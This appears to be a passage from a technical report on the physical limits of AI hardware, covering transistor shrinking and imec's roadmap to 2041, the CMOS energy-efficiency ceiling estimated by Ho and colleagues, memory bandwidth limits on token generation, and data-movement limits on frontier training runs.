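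Tunnelling from source to drain has no such remedy, because the channel itself is the barrier. The same formula shows how short the channel can get. In a silicon channel with a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, about one electron in 100,000 has enough thermal energy to go over the barrier at room temperature. Fewer than one in a trillion tunnel through if the channel is 12 nanometres long, but about one in 200,000 do if it is 5 nanometres long. That is comparable to the thermal leak, and no gate design can reduce it much. Channels have stayed longer than 5 nanometres because the gate loses control of them before they get that short.

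### Variation and memory cells

A channel 20 nanometres wide, 12 long and 10 thick contains about 120,000 silicon atoms. Engineers used to set a transistor's threshold voltage by doping the channel, which means adding a few foreign atoms. At one foreign atom per 50,000, such a channel would have two or three on average, but by chance some would have none and others five. Designers of recent transistors therefore leave the channel almost undoped and set the threshold with the gate materials. But in imec's latest stacked transistors, the gaps are too tight to vary the thickness of the gate metal. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes adding lanthanum atoms inside the insulator instead. In one test this moved the threshold by about 30 millivolts, enough to change the leakage threefold.

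Small differences between transistors matter because a chip has so many of them. If threshold voltages vary with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts, about 100 transistors in a chip of 100 billion will have thresholds more than 120 millivolts too high. Designers have to supply enough voltage to switch those too, or include spare parts to replace them.

Shrinking transistors causes the most trouble in memory cells. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in SRAM, memory that holds each bit in a loop of transistors, usually six to a cell. The cell works only if its transistors are well matched, but designers make them as small as they can because a chip has so many cells. For example, the Japanese start-up Rapidus has demonstrated working transistors of the newest type, but Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that making memory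 cells out of them is proving much harder.

SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, the smallest SRAM cell had an area of 0.021 square micrometres in 2020 and was the same size on the N3E process in 2023. For its A14 process, due in 2028, TSMC reports a cell below 0.017 square micrometres, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). The area would then have fallen by about a fifth in eight years, whereas Moore's law would have cut it to a sixteenth. On a chip that is half logic and half SRAM, halving the logic area alone shrinks the chip by only a quarter.

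### Wires

A transistor has to charge the wire that connects it to the next one, and thinner wires resist current more. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. If engineers shrink a wire's width and height to 70% of their original size but keep its length the same, its resistance doubles, and signals take about twice as long to cross it. If they also shorten the wire to 70% of its original length, the delay stays the same, while the transistors at either end get faster.

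As copper wires shrink, their resistance rises faster than this simple rule predicts. Below a few tens of nanometres, electrons collide with the sides of the wire as well as with the atoms inside it. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from drifting into the insulator, and the lining takes up a larger share of the wire as the wire narrows. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes imec's plan to replace copper with ruthenium and to leave air gaps between the wires, which lowers their capacitance.

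Another remedy is to deliver power from the back of the chip, and Intel and TSMC have developed ways to do this. In most chips, power enters from the front and crosses 15 or more layers of wiring to reach the transistors. This wastes energy, and the power wires take up space that signal wires could use.

### Lithography and cost

Factories print these patterns with light, a process called lithography. The narrowest line they can print in one exposure is about

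0.32 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and 0.32 is a factor for the printing process. Today's best machines, from the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 they print lines 13 nanometres wide, and ASML's new "High NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, reach 8 nanometres. Each line needs a gap beside it, so the closest spacing, or pitch, is twice those figures, 26 and 16 nanometres. An aperture of 0.75, which ASML has discussed but not yet built, would allow a pitch of about 12.

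A factory can print a denser pattern in several exposures, so these figures don't set a firm limit on the size of a transistor. Every extra exposure takes time and can add defects. Buying a High NA machine, at roughly 350 million euros, is therefore a business decision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, Intel plans to use High NA for its 1.4-nanometre generation, but TSMC doesn't.

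No amount of money can remove the 60-millivolt limit or tunnelling from a silicon transistor at room temperature, because both are physical. Weak gate control, variation and resistive wires also have physical causes, but engineers can work around them with new shapes and materials, which make each wafer more expensive. If a new process adds 30 percent to the price of a wafer and fits 20 percent more transistors on it, each transistor costs 8 percent more than before. Moore's law in its original sense has then stopped, even though transistors are still getting smaller. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports that the industry has always been reluctant to adopt a new type of transistor, because of the huge investment in tools, and wants any new design to last for several generations.

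### From flat transistors to stacked ones

Chipmakers have changed the shape of the transistor twice so far, both times to give the gate more control over the channel.

- **Planar.** The channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon, and the gate covers only its top. Current can leak through the silicon underneath, where the gate's influence is weak.
- **Fin.** The channel stands up as a thin ridge, and the gate wraps round three of its sides. Intel introduced this design in 2011, and other companies followed.
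- **Gate-all-around.** The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. Designers can make the sheets wide for more current or narrow to save power. TSMC first used this design for N2, its present generation.

Once the gate surrounds the channel, no side is left to cover. The next design, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), saves space by stacking the two types of transistor that CMOS needs, n and p, one on top of the other. In earlier designs, they sit side by side with a gap between them.

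Stacking the two transistors is difficult. Engineers can carve both out of one tall stack of layers, which requires etching and filling very deep, narrow gaps. They can also make one after the other, with a separate mask for each. This makes each step simpler, but the wafer has to be turned over twice, and it distorts. Imec expects the first method to reach factories sooner. In the test devices it presented in 2026, 85 percent of the lower transistors worked, up from 45 percent. At that rate, a circuit that needed fifteen of them would still fail more than 90 percent of the time, and a processor needs billions. TrendForce reports that TSMC has gone further, with a CFET test circuit of about 1,000 transistors.

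Smaller cells are also not automatically faster. As a cell shrinks, its channels narrow and carry less current, and the stray capacitance between its parts matters more. Imec's researchers simulated a loop of 15 CFET inverters, whose speed depends on the ratio of current to capacitance. With cells of the size planned for 2033, the loop ran about as fast as one built with today's N2 transistors only if engineers first reduced the stray capacitance. Each later generation needed further changes just to maintain that speed without too much extra heat, whereas three generations of Dennard scaling would have nearly tripled it.

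Beyond CFETs, imec hopes to replace the silicon in the channel. A shorter channel also has to be thinner, or current will leak through the parts farthest from the gate. But electrons move much less easily through very thin silicon. Some other materials still conduct well in sheets three atoms thick, about 0.7 nanometres. The best candidates are molybdenum disulphide for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type ones.

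The thinness that makes these sheets attractive also makes them hard to work with. Good ones usually grow at around 1,000 °C, which would ruin a partly finished chip, so engineers grow them elsewhere and must transfer them without tearing them. The surface has almost no free chemical bonds for an insulator to attach to. Replacing even one atom to dope the sheet disturbs the current far more than it would in a block of silicon. Progress has still been quick. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC made both types of transistor on one full-sized wafer with standard production tools, and that 94 percent of the devices worked. However, their gates were 28 nanometres long, so the experiment tested manufacturing but did not yet test very short channels.

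### What imec plans up to 2041

Chipmakers call each generation of chips a node. The names N2 and A14 suggest 2 nanometres and 14 ångströms (1.4 nanometres), but the 2 in N2 isn't the measured length of any part of the chip. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the names "industry marketing" and identifies two distances that do measure progress.

Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives an area that serves as a proxy for the size of logic circuits in general. Gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one transistor's gate to the centre of the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, one of the ready-made blocks, such as a NAND gate, that designers assemble into a chip. These cells all have the same height but differ in width. The height depends on how many parallel wires have to fit across the cell. An N2 cell has room for six wires at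 a pitch of 22 nanometres, so it is 132 nanometres high.

Imec published its latest roadmap in May 2026. The table uses the figures that Tom's Hardware reported, and the last column follows from them.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
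| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The unit of area falls from 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres to 39 × 50 = 1,950, a factor of about 3.2 in twelve years, so density doubles about every seven years. Doubling every two years would increase it 64-fold over the same period. Most of the gain comes from cell height, which falls by a factor of 2.6, while the gate pitch falls by only 1.2 and doesn't change from A10 to A5. The roadmap is evidence that Moore's law is still alive, as Tom's Hardware claims, only if the law no longer specifies how fast density doubles.

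Even the slower rate may be optimistic, because imec keeps pushing back its dates. Imec expects atomically thin channels at the A2 node, which the new roadmap puts at around 2041. In 2022 it expected A2 in 2036, as Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* reported, and by 2025 the date was 2039, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*. CFETs have slipped further. Imec (2018) first proposed them for the nodes just after N3, which went into production in 2022. The May roadmap puts them at A7 in 2033. In November imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said they would not be truly commercial until A5 in 2036, as 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) reported. IBM thinks its own stacked design could reach production in as little as five years, but no chipmaker has announced a production date for CFETs.

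The table covers logic but not SRAM, and it also leaves out what chipmakers gain by stacking whole layers of circuits. Huawei already does this in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, and according to 快科技 it raised the number of transistors per square millimetre by 53.5 percent. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area, but it doesn't make them cheaper or more efficient, and the heat from the layers still has to be removed.

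TSMC's plans for its next process, A14, suggest that the near-term part of the roadmap is realistic. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that trial production is planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. The company expects A14 to be about 20 percent denser than N2, in line with imec's figure. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 will run up to 14 percent faster than N2P, an improved version of N2, or use 23 percent less power at the same speed. That power saving allows 1.3 times as many operations per joule, whereas a single generation of Dennard scaling nearly tripled them.

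### Earlier forecasts of the end

The semiconductor industry's 2015 roadmap predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), because manufacturers would no longer find smaller transistors worth the money and would stack them instead. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the next edition had moved the date to about 2024 and gave physical reasons for the limit. They expected the channel to stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres because the gate would lose control of anything shorter, and the gate pitch to stop at 24 nanometres because there would be no room left for the electrical contacts.

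Both dates have passed and density is still rising, so 2038 or 2041 may not be a final limit. But the engineers of 2017 were too optimistic about how small transistors would get. The gate pitch in 2026 is still 48 nanometres, twice the minimum they expected by 2024, and imec doesn't plan to go below 39 nanometres before the 2040s.

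## How much more computing can a joule buy?

The number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2000, and has doubled about every 2.7 years since. How much more it can improve depends on the minimum energy a CMOS chip needs for each operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that CMOS chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of the best chips at the time.

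### A model of the CMOS ceiling

The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches an operation needs. Each switch charges at least one wire, so N also counts the wires. L is the average length of a wire, C its capacitance per metre, and V the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for a chip optimised as far as physics and engineering might allow.

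| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, joules per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 33 |
| N, switches or wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 100 |
| C, farads per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 |
| L, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 | 15 |
| V, volts | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 (36 when squared) |

The range for Q is about 7kT to 240kT at room temperature. Its lower end is well above the Landauer limit because transistors have to switch reliably.

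The lower figure for N starts from a multiplier for 4-bit whole numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. In a typical chip, around a tenth of the transistors switch in any one cycle, which gives 30. The upper figure allows for ten times as many transistors, nearly all of them switching. Real chips do have a tenfold overhead in transistors. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it performs in a cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

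The low ends of the wire ranges are optimistic. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance per metre, although it barely changed between 2007 and 2022 and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no reduction for another 15 years. They take the average wire to be five times as long as the gate pitch. Their longest value, 190 nanometres, matches the 38-nanometre pitch that the roadmap projected for 2037. Their shortest is based on transistors only 2.5 nanometres wide, small enough for electrons to tunnel through the channel.

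The voltage range is a compromise between conflicting results. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, though Ho and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a practical chip. Simulated circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, because below that the extra energy lost to leakage exceeds the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Other engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

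Ho and colleagues also calculated leakage but left it out. In a chip with as many transistors as the H100, older flat transistors that each leak about 10 billionths of an ampere would waste 520 watts. By the same calculation, fin-shaped transistors can waste as little as about a hundredth of a watt, but only if the voltage stays high enough to turn them off properly.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and charging the wires takes 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead ran a simulation that drew values at random from all the ranges. Its average is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, because in many draws either the switches or the wires use far more energy than their middle value and dominate the total.

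One standard deviation in the simulation is a factor of five in either direction. In their summary for general readers, Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. Under their model, there is still roughly a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

The number of switches per operation contributes most to this uncertainty. It has the widest range, and it multiplies both halves of the formula, so a chip that needs ten times as many switches has a ceiling ten times lower. Voltage contributes the second most. The industry's roadmap for 2037 puts voltage, wire length and capacitance near the top of their ranges. If all three stay at the top and the other quantities take their middle values, the ceiling is only 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FP4 operations per joule. The factor of 200 therefore depends on improvements in wires and voltage that chipmakers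 haven't planned.

### What chips achieve in late 2026

The table shows the peak efficiency of several AI chips in each number format, in trillions of operations per joule.

| Chip | Power (watts) | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
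| AMD MI455X | 1,700 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 23.7 |
| *Estimated CMOS ceiling* | | *290* | *1,200* | *4,700* |

The speeds of the two newest chips come from a comparison by StorageReview. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and makes it partly on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Its lead over Rubin is uncertain because the power figure is a projection reported by Tom's Hardware. The TPU's power is also an estimate, from heise online's *Microsoft Azure*. For Maia 200, this report's table uses the 750 watts in Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement, though heise online lists 880.

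*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two standard power settings for Rubin. The 1,800-watt setting gives the best efficiency. The 2,300-watt setting increases a whole rack's power use by 20 percent but its performance by much less. If Rubin reaches its peak speed only at 2,300 watts, its efficiency figures in the table are about a quarter too high.

Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second for Rubin, higher than the 35 × 10¹⁵ used here. The higher figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt it will mean much in practice. By Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 of these GPUs, so each gets 2,500 watts, including its share of cooling, networking and other processors. At peak, the site then performs 14 trillion FP4 operations per joule.

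Ho and colleagues converted their ceiling from FP4 to FP16 by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a multiplier does. An FP16 operation then takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation, so the ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency and about 100 times the MI455X's. Reaching the ceiling from the H100 takes nearly eight doublings of efficiency, of which the MI455X has achieved about one.

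In FP4, the MI455X is still about 200 times below the ceiling. The difference arises because real chips run FP4 about eight times as fast as FP16, while the ceiling is 16 times as high. If the ceiling also rose only eightfold, the H100 would have started about 400 times below it in FP16. The assumption about how the ceiling scales with bits therefore changes the estimated gap by a factor of two, apart from any assumptions about transistors or wires.

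### Better circuits and fewer bits

Moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on an MI455X would give about 17 times as many operations per joule. Using fewer bits accounts for a factor of eight, and improvement within FP16 accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1. That 2.1-fold gain took almost four years, or about 20 percent a year.

FP16 figures alone somewhat understate engineers' progress, though, because they stopped giving the format priority. Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix circuits only for FP8 and FP4. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast at FP16 as its predecessor, Blackwell, but it uses 1,800–2,300 watts, up from 1,000–1,400. So Rubin does hardly any more FP16 work per joule than Blackwell did.

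Epoch AI counts bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, when it tracks the cost of computing. The best efficiency, measured in bit-operations per joule, has risen about fourfold from the H100 to the MI455X, or a little over 40 percent a year. Some of this gain can't be repeated, because designers can shift a chip's resources from FP16 to smaller formats only once.

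The gains from shrinking number formats are nearly over too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds "little or no room to shrink further" below 4 bits. A number needs at least one bit, so formats can be halved at most twice more. Each halving usually about doubles speed, so two would make computation about four times faster.

Operations per joule also don't measure everything a user cares about. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that early Rubin systems running the language model DeepSeek R1 did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell systems, although peak FP4 operations per joule only roughly doubled. Rubin also has nearly three times the memory bandwidth, and a chip that spends less time waiting for data gets closer to its peak.

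### When chips could reach the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the usual figure for the long-run trend. At that rate, a gain by a factor G takes

ln G / ln 1.4 years

which is about 12 years for 50-fold, 16 for 200-fold and 21 for 1,000-fold. Counting from the end of 2023, when Ho and colleagues published their estimate, CMOS would reach its ceiling between about 2035 and 2044, with a middle estimate of 2039. Starting again from the MI455X gives 2040 if the remaining gap is 100-fold and 2042 if it is 200-fold.

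The growth rate is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's 2026 overview gives both 40 percent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but the second is only 29 percent a year. It also lists Nvidia's B200, from 2024, as about three times as efficient as the A100, from 2020, which works out to 32 percent a year. Better manufacturing accounts for only part of these rates. TSMC's A14 process, which follows N2P by about two years, should allow 1.3 times as many operations per joule, or a gain of 14 percent a year.

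| Improvement per year | Years to gain 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Epoch AI's trend) | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| 29% (doubling every 2.7 years) | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| 20% (FP16 since the H100) | 21 | 29 | 38 |
| 14% (manufacturing alone) | 30 | 40 | 53 |

At the slower rates, chips would not reach the ceiling until after mid-century, but they would be less efficient in every year before then, which would make computing more expensive. Because the easy gains from smaller number formats are ending, efficiency gains of 14 to 30 percent a year look more likely for the 2030s than 40 percent, unless designers find large savings elsewhere.

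Specialisation may bring some gains in efficiency. A chip that uses fewer transistors for control in each operation does more computing per joule without better manufacturing, and the model's range for N leaves plenty of room for this. Running chips more slowly at lower voltage also saves energy, and some cloud companies already run their GPUs below full power. Slower chips mean buying more of them for the same work, so this makes sense when electricity is scarcer than chips.

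Progress could also end sooner. The lower ceiling of 2.4 × 10¹⁴, which follows from the roadmap's figures for wires and voltage, is only about ten times what the MI455X achieves. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach it around 2033.

### The Landauer limit in operations

The CMOS ceiling applies to only one technology. The Landauer limit sets a higher ceiling for any computer that erases bits, but converting it into operations per joule requires knowing how many bits each operation erases.

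Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a research note on these limits in 2025. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that each 8-bit arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits, and Forethought adds a little for intermediate results. Since a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 3 million times the 10¹³ that Forethought gives for chips in 2025.

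An ordinary multiplier erases far more than ten bits. Each time new numbers arrive, every gate overwrites its previous output, and each overwritten output is an erased bit. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used has 16 AND gates, eight full adders and four half adders, which add two bits instead of three. A full adder contains five gates and a half adder two, so the total is

16 + (8 × 5) + (4 × 2) = 64 gates

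This is the right size for FP8, because the most precise common version of that format has four significant bits, including a leading 1 that the chip doesn't store. Multiplying two such numbers also means adding their exponents, which takes about 20 more gates. The multiplication therefore erases roughly 80 bits, not counting the circuits that round the product and add it to a running total. For 8-bit whole numbers, the same design needs 320 gates.

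If each operation erases 80 bits, the Landauer limit is about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Forethought describes its higher figure as a limit for "non-reversible computing", but a chip would need reversible computing, such as Bennett's method of undoing intermediate results, to erase as few as ten bits per operation.

Requiring switches to be reliable lowers the limit further. The middle of the model's range for the energy of one switch is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 60 times the Landauer limit. If each of the 80 bits takes that much energy, the limit falls to about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, some 6,000 times what the MI455X achieves in FP8. That reduces Forethought's six and a half orders of magnitude to fewer than four, without counting any energy for wires. Even so, the Landauer limit is too far above the CMOS ceiling to be what stops conventional chips from improving.

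### Computing at the ceiling

Once chips stop becoming more efficient, ten times as much computing takes ten times as much electricity. So far, electricity has been a small part of the cost. Ho and colleagues compared the H100's 2023 price of about $30,000 with the roughly $3,000 of electricity it would use over five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became much cheaper and their efficiency stayed the same, electricity would become the main expense.

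At the same price, a dollar buys 36 million joules. A chip at the estimated ceiling could perform about 10²² FP16 operations with that energy, no matter how cheap the chip was to make. A training run of 10³⁰ FP16 operations would need at least $100 million of electricity, compared with more than $9 billion on the MI455X at its peak speed.

Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the efficiency ceiling, supplied with as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ FP16 operations in a year. That is roughly ten billion times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

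Growth would become harder to sustain long before that. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If efficiency also rises by 40 percent a year, the computing in the largest data centre more than triples annually. Without efficiency gains, power capacity would have to double about every seven months to keep up that pace. Better algorithms could raise effective compute, but further growth in physical computing would require more power stations or electricity diverted from other uses.

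## Is moving data a tighter limit than arithmetic?

Moving data is already a tighter limit than arithmetic when a chip generates text, because the chip spends far more time and energy fetching numbers than multiplying them. Training mostly avoids this problem because a chip can use each number it fetches thousands of times, but the largest training runs may start to lose that advantage within a few years.

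### The memory wall

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer with one memory for both program and data, separate from the unit that does arithmetic. Nearly all computers still have this layout, so every number has to travel between the memory and the arithmetic unit. In 1977 John Backus of IBM named the connection between them the von Neumann bottleneck.

Moving data has become a tighter limit because arithmetic has sped up faster than memory, a trend engineers call the memory wall. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, grew only 17-fold.

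Moving data is a tighter limit partly because arithmetic circuits can fill a chip's whole area, while data from outside usually enters at the edge. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 26 by 33 millimetres, and that designers usually reserve two edges for memory. A stack of the newest type, HBM4, takes up about 15 millimetres of edge, so at most four fit along those two edges. Nvidia's Rubin joins two dies and has eight stacks.

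### The energy to fetch a number

The table compares the energy of one multiplication with the energy of fetching an 8-bit number.

| Operation | Picojoules per bit | Picojoules per 8-bit number | Multiplication = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two FP8 numbers and add the result to a total | – | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fetch from SRAM on the same chip | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Receive from a neighbouring chip on the same board | 1.3 | 10 | 40 |
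| Fetch from HBM4 beside the chip | 2.2–6.7 | 18–54 | 70–220 |
| Receive from a distant chip by optical fibre | 19 | 150 | 600 |

The first row comes from gate-level simulations of a circuit at the 5-nanometre generation in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). Wu and colleagues estimated the SRAM figure and the lower HBM4 figure. Nvidia has published figures of 1.3 picojoules per bit for its short links between chips and 30 watts for a plug-in optical transceiver that carries 1.6 trillion bits per second, which works out to 19 picojoules per bit. The rows for other chips include only the energy used by the link, not the energy the other chip uses to read the number from its own memory.

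The HBM estimates differ by a factor of three. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory of three Nvidia H200 GPUs, which use HBM3E, the previous type. The memory drew 248 watts per GPU, about a third of the GPU's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit, more than twice the estimate by Wu and colleagues for HBM3E. The model that Olgun and colleagues checked against these measurements gives 6.2–6.7 picojoules per bit for HBM4, which is probably closer to what a working machine would use.

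Most of this energy goes into charging wires. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, breaks down the energy needed to read HBM. Opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 picojoules per bit, and crossing the interface to the processor takes 0.25. Moving the bit inside the stack takes 0.2 for every millimetre, plus 0.15 for every layer it passes through. At 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre, moving an 8-bit number 0.15 millimetres takes as much energy as multiplying it.

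Unless memory also improves, only work that uses each byte from memory tens of thousands of times would come close to the estimated CMOS ceiling on efficiency. Reading a byte from HBM4 takes 54 picojoules, the same energy as 640 FP8 operations at the MI455X's peak efficiency. If arithmetic reached the ceiling and memory didn't improve, reading that byte would take the same energy as 64,000 operations.

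### One token from a large model

A language model has to use every active weight to produce each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights in FP8, or 100 gigabytes, and runs on one Rubin GPU for one user. By Nvidia's specifications, which Wccftech reproduces, Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes per second and its circuits perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second. For each token,

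reading the weights takes 10¹¹ bytes ÷ (22 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 4.5 milliseconds

arithmetic takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP ÷ (17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 0.011 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are busy only 0.25% of the time. The user gets at most 220 tokens per second, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not change that. At the higher HBM4 figure, reading the weights takes about 5 joules, compared with 0.025 joules for the arithmetic.

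Batching helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for many users. With about 400 users, arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But each conversation also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results. If each cache takes 1 gigabyte, Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory have room for the weights and 188 users. Reading everything then takes 13 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic takes 2.1, so the arithmetic circuits are busy 16 percent of the time. Compared with serving one user, total output rises 65-fold, to about 14,000 tokens per second, but each user waits three times as long for a token.

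Real systems gain less from serving several users at once when the model is small and the conversations are long. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are developing a rival chip, tested Nvidia's B300 with a model of 1.7 billion weights and conversations of about 16,000 tokens. Going from one user to sixteen cut the energy per token from 994 to 347 millijoules and tripled each user's wait. The arithmetic alone would need 0.89 millijoules per token. They attribute more than a millisecond of delay per token to software and launching work on the chip, so memory doesn't account for all of the difference.

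Processing a prompt is easier than generating a reply because the model already has all the prompt's tokens and can process them together. The limit on processing a prompt is therefore often arithmetic rather than data movement.

Better memory and software can make a chip more useful without faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

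### Training runs that outgrow their links

Training processes millions of tokens at once, so each weight is used many times. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers, so larger matrices need less data per operation. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, arithmetic and memory transfers take equally long when d is about 900.

Larger training runs have to cut the matrices into smaller pieces. A common rule is to train a model with twice as many weights on twice as many tokens, which takes four times as much computing. The developer then needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time. Unless the number of tokens per step also doubles, each chip gets a smaller share of every step, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

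*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) simulated how large a training run can get before moving data slows it down. Developers can divide the work among chips by tokens, by layers, by parts of a matrix, or by "experts", which are blocks of a model that each process only some of the tokens. The simulation searched for the fastest combination of these methods. In a three-month run on H100s, each GPU did less than 80 percent of the work it could sustain alone once the run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its connections.

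Past that point, a developer can still train a larger model by wasting more of each chip's time. Delay eventually makes even this impossible, because some steps must wait for others:

1. One training step goes forwards and then backwards through the layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. With 100 layers, that makes 400 in a row. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, the step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
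2. Three months allow 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest model has 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
4. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

Extra chips can't raise this limit, since each multiplication has to wait for the previous one. The largest possible run is proportional to

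(tokens per step × training time ÷ (layers × delay))²

so doubling the training time or the batch, the set of tokens in each step, allows four times as much computing. Any error in the assumptions also grows when squared, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### How close training runs are

The largest known training run by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the largest run may already be closer to that level than Grok 4 was.

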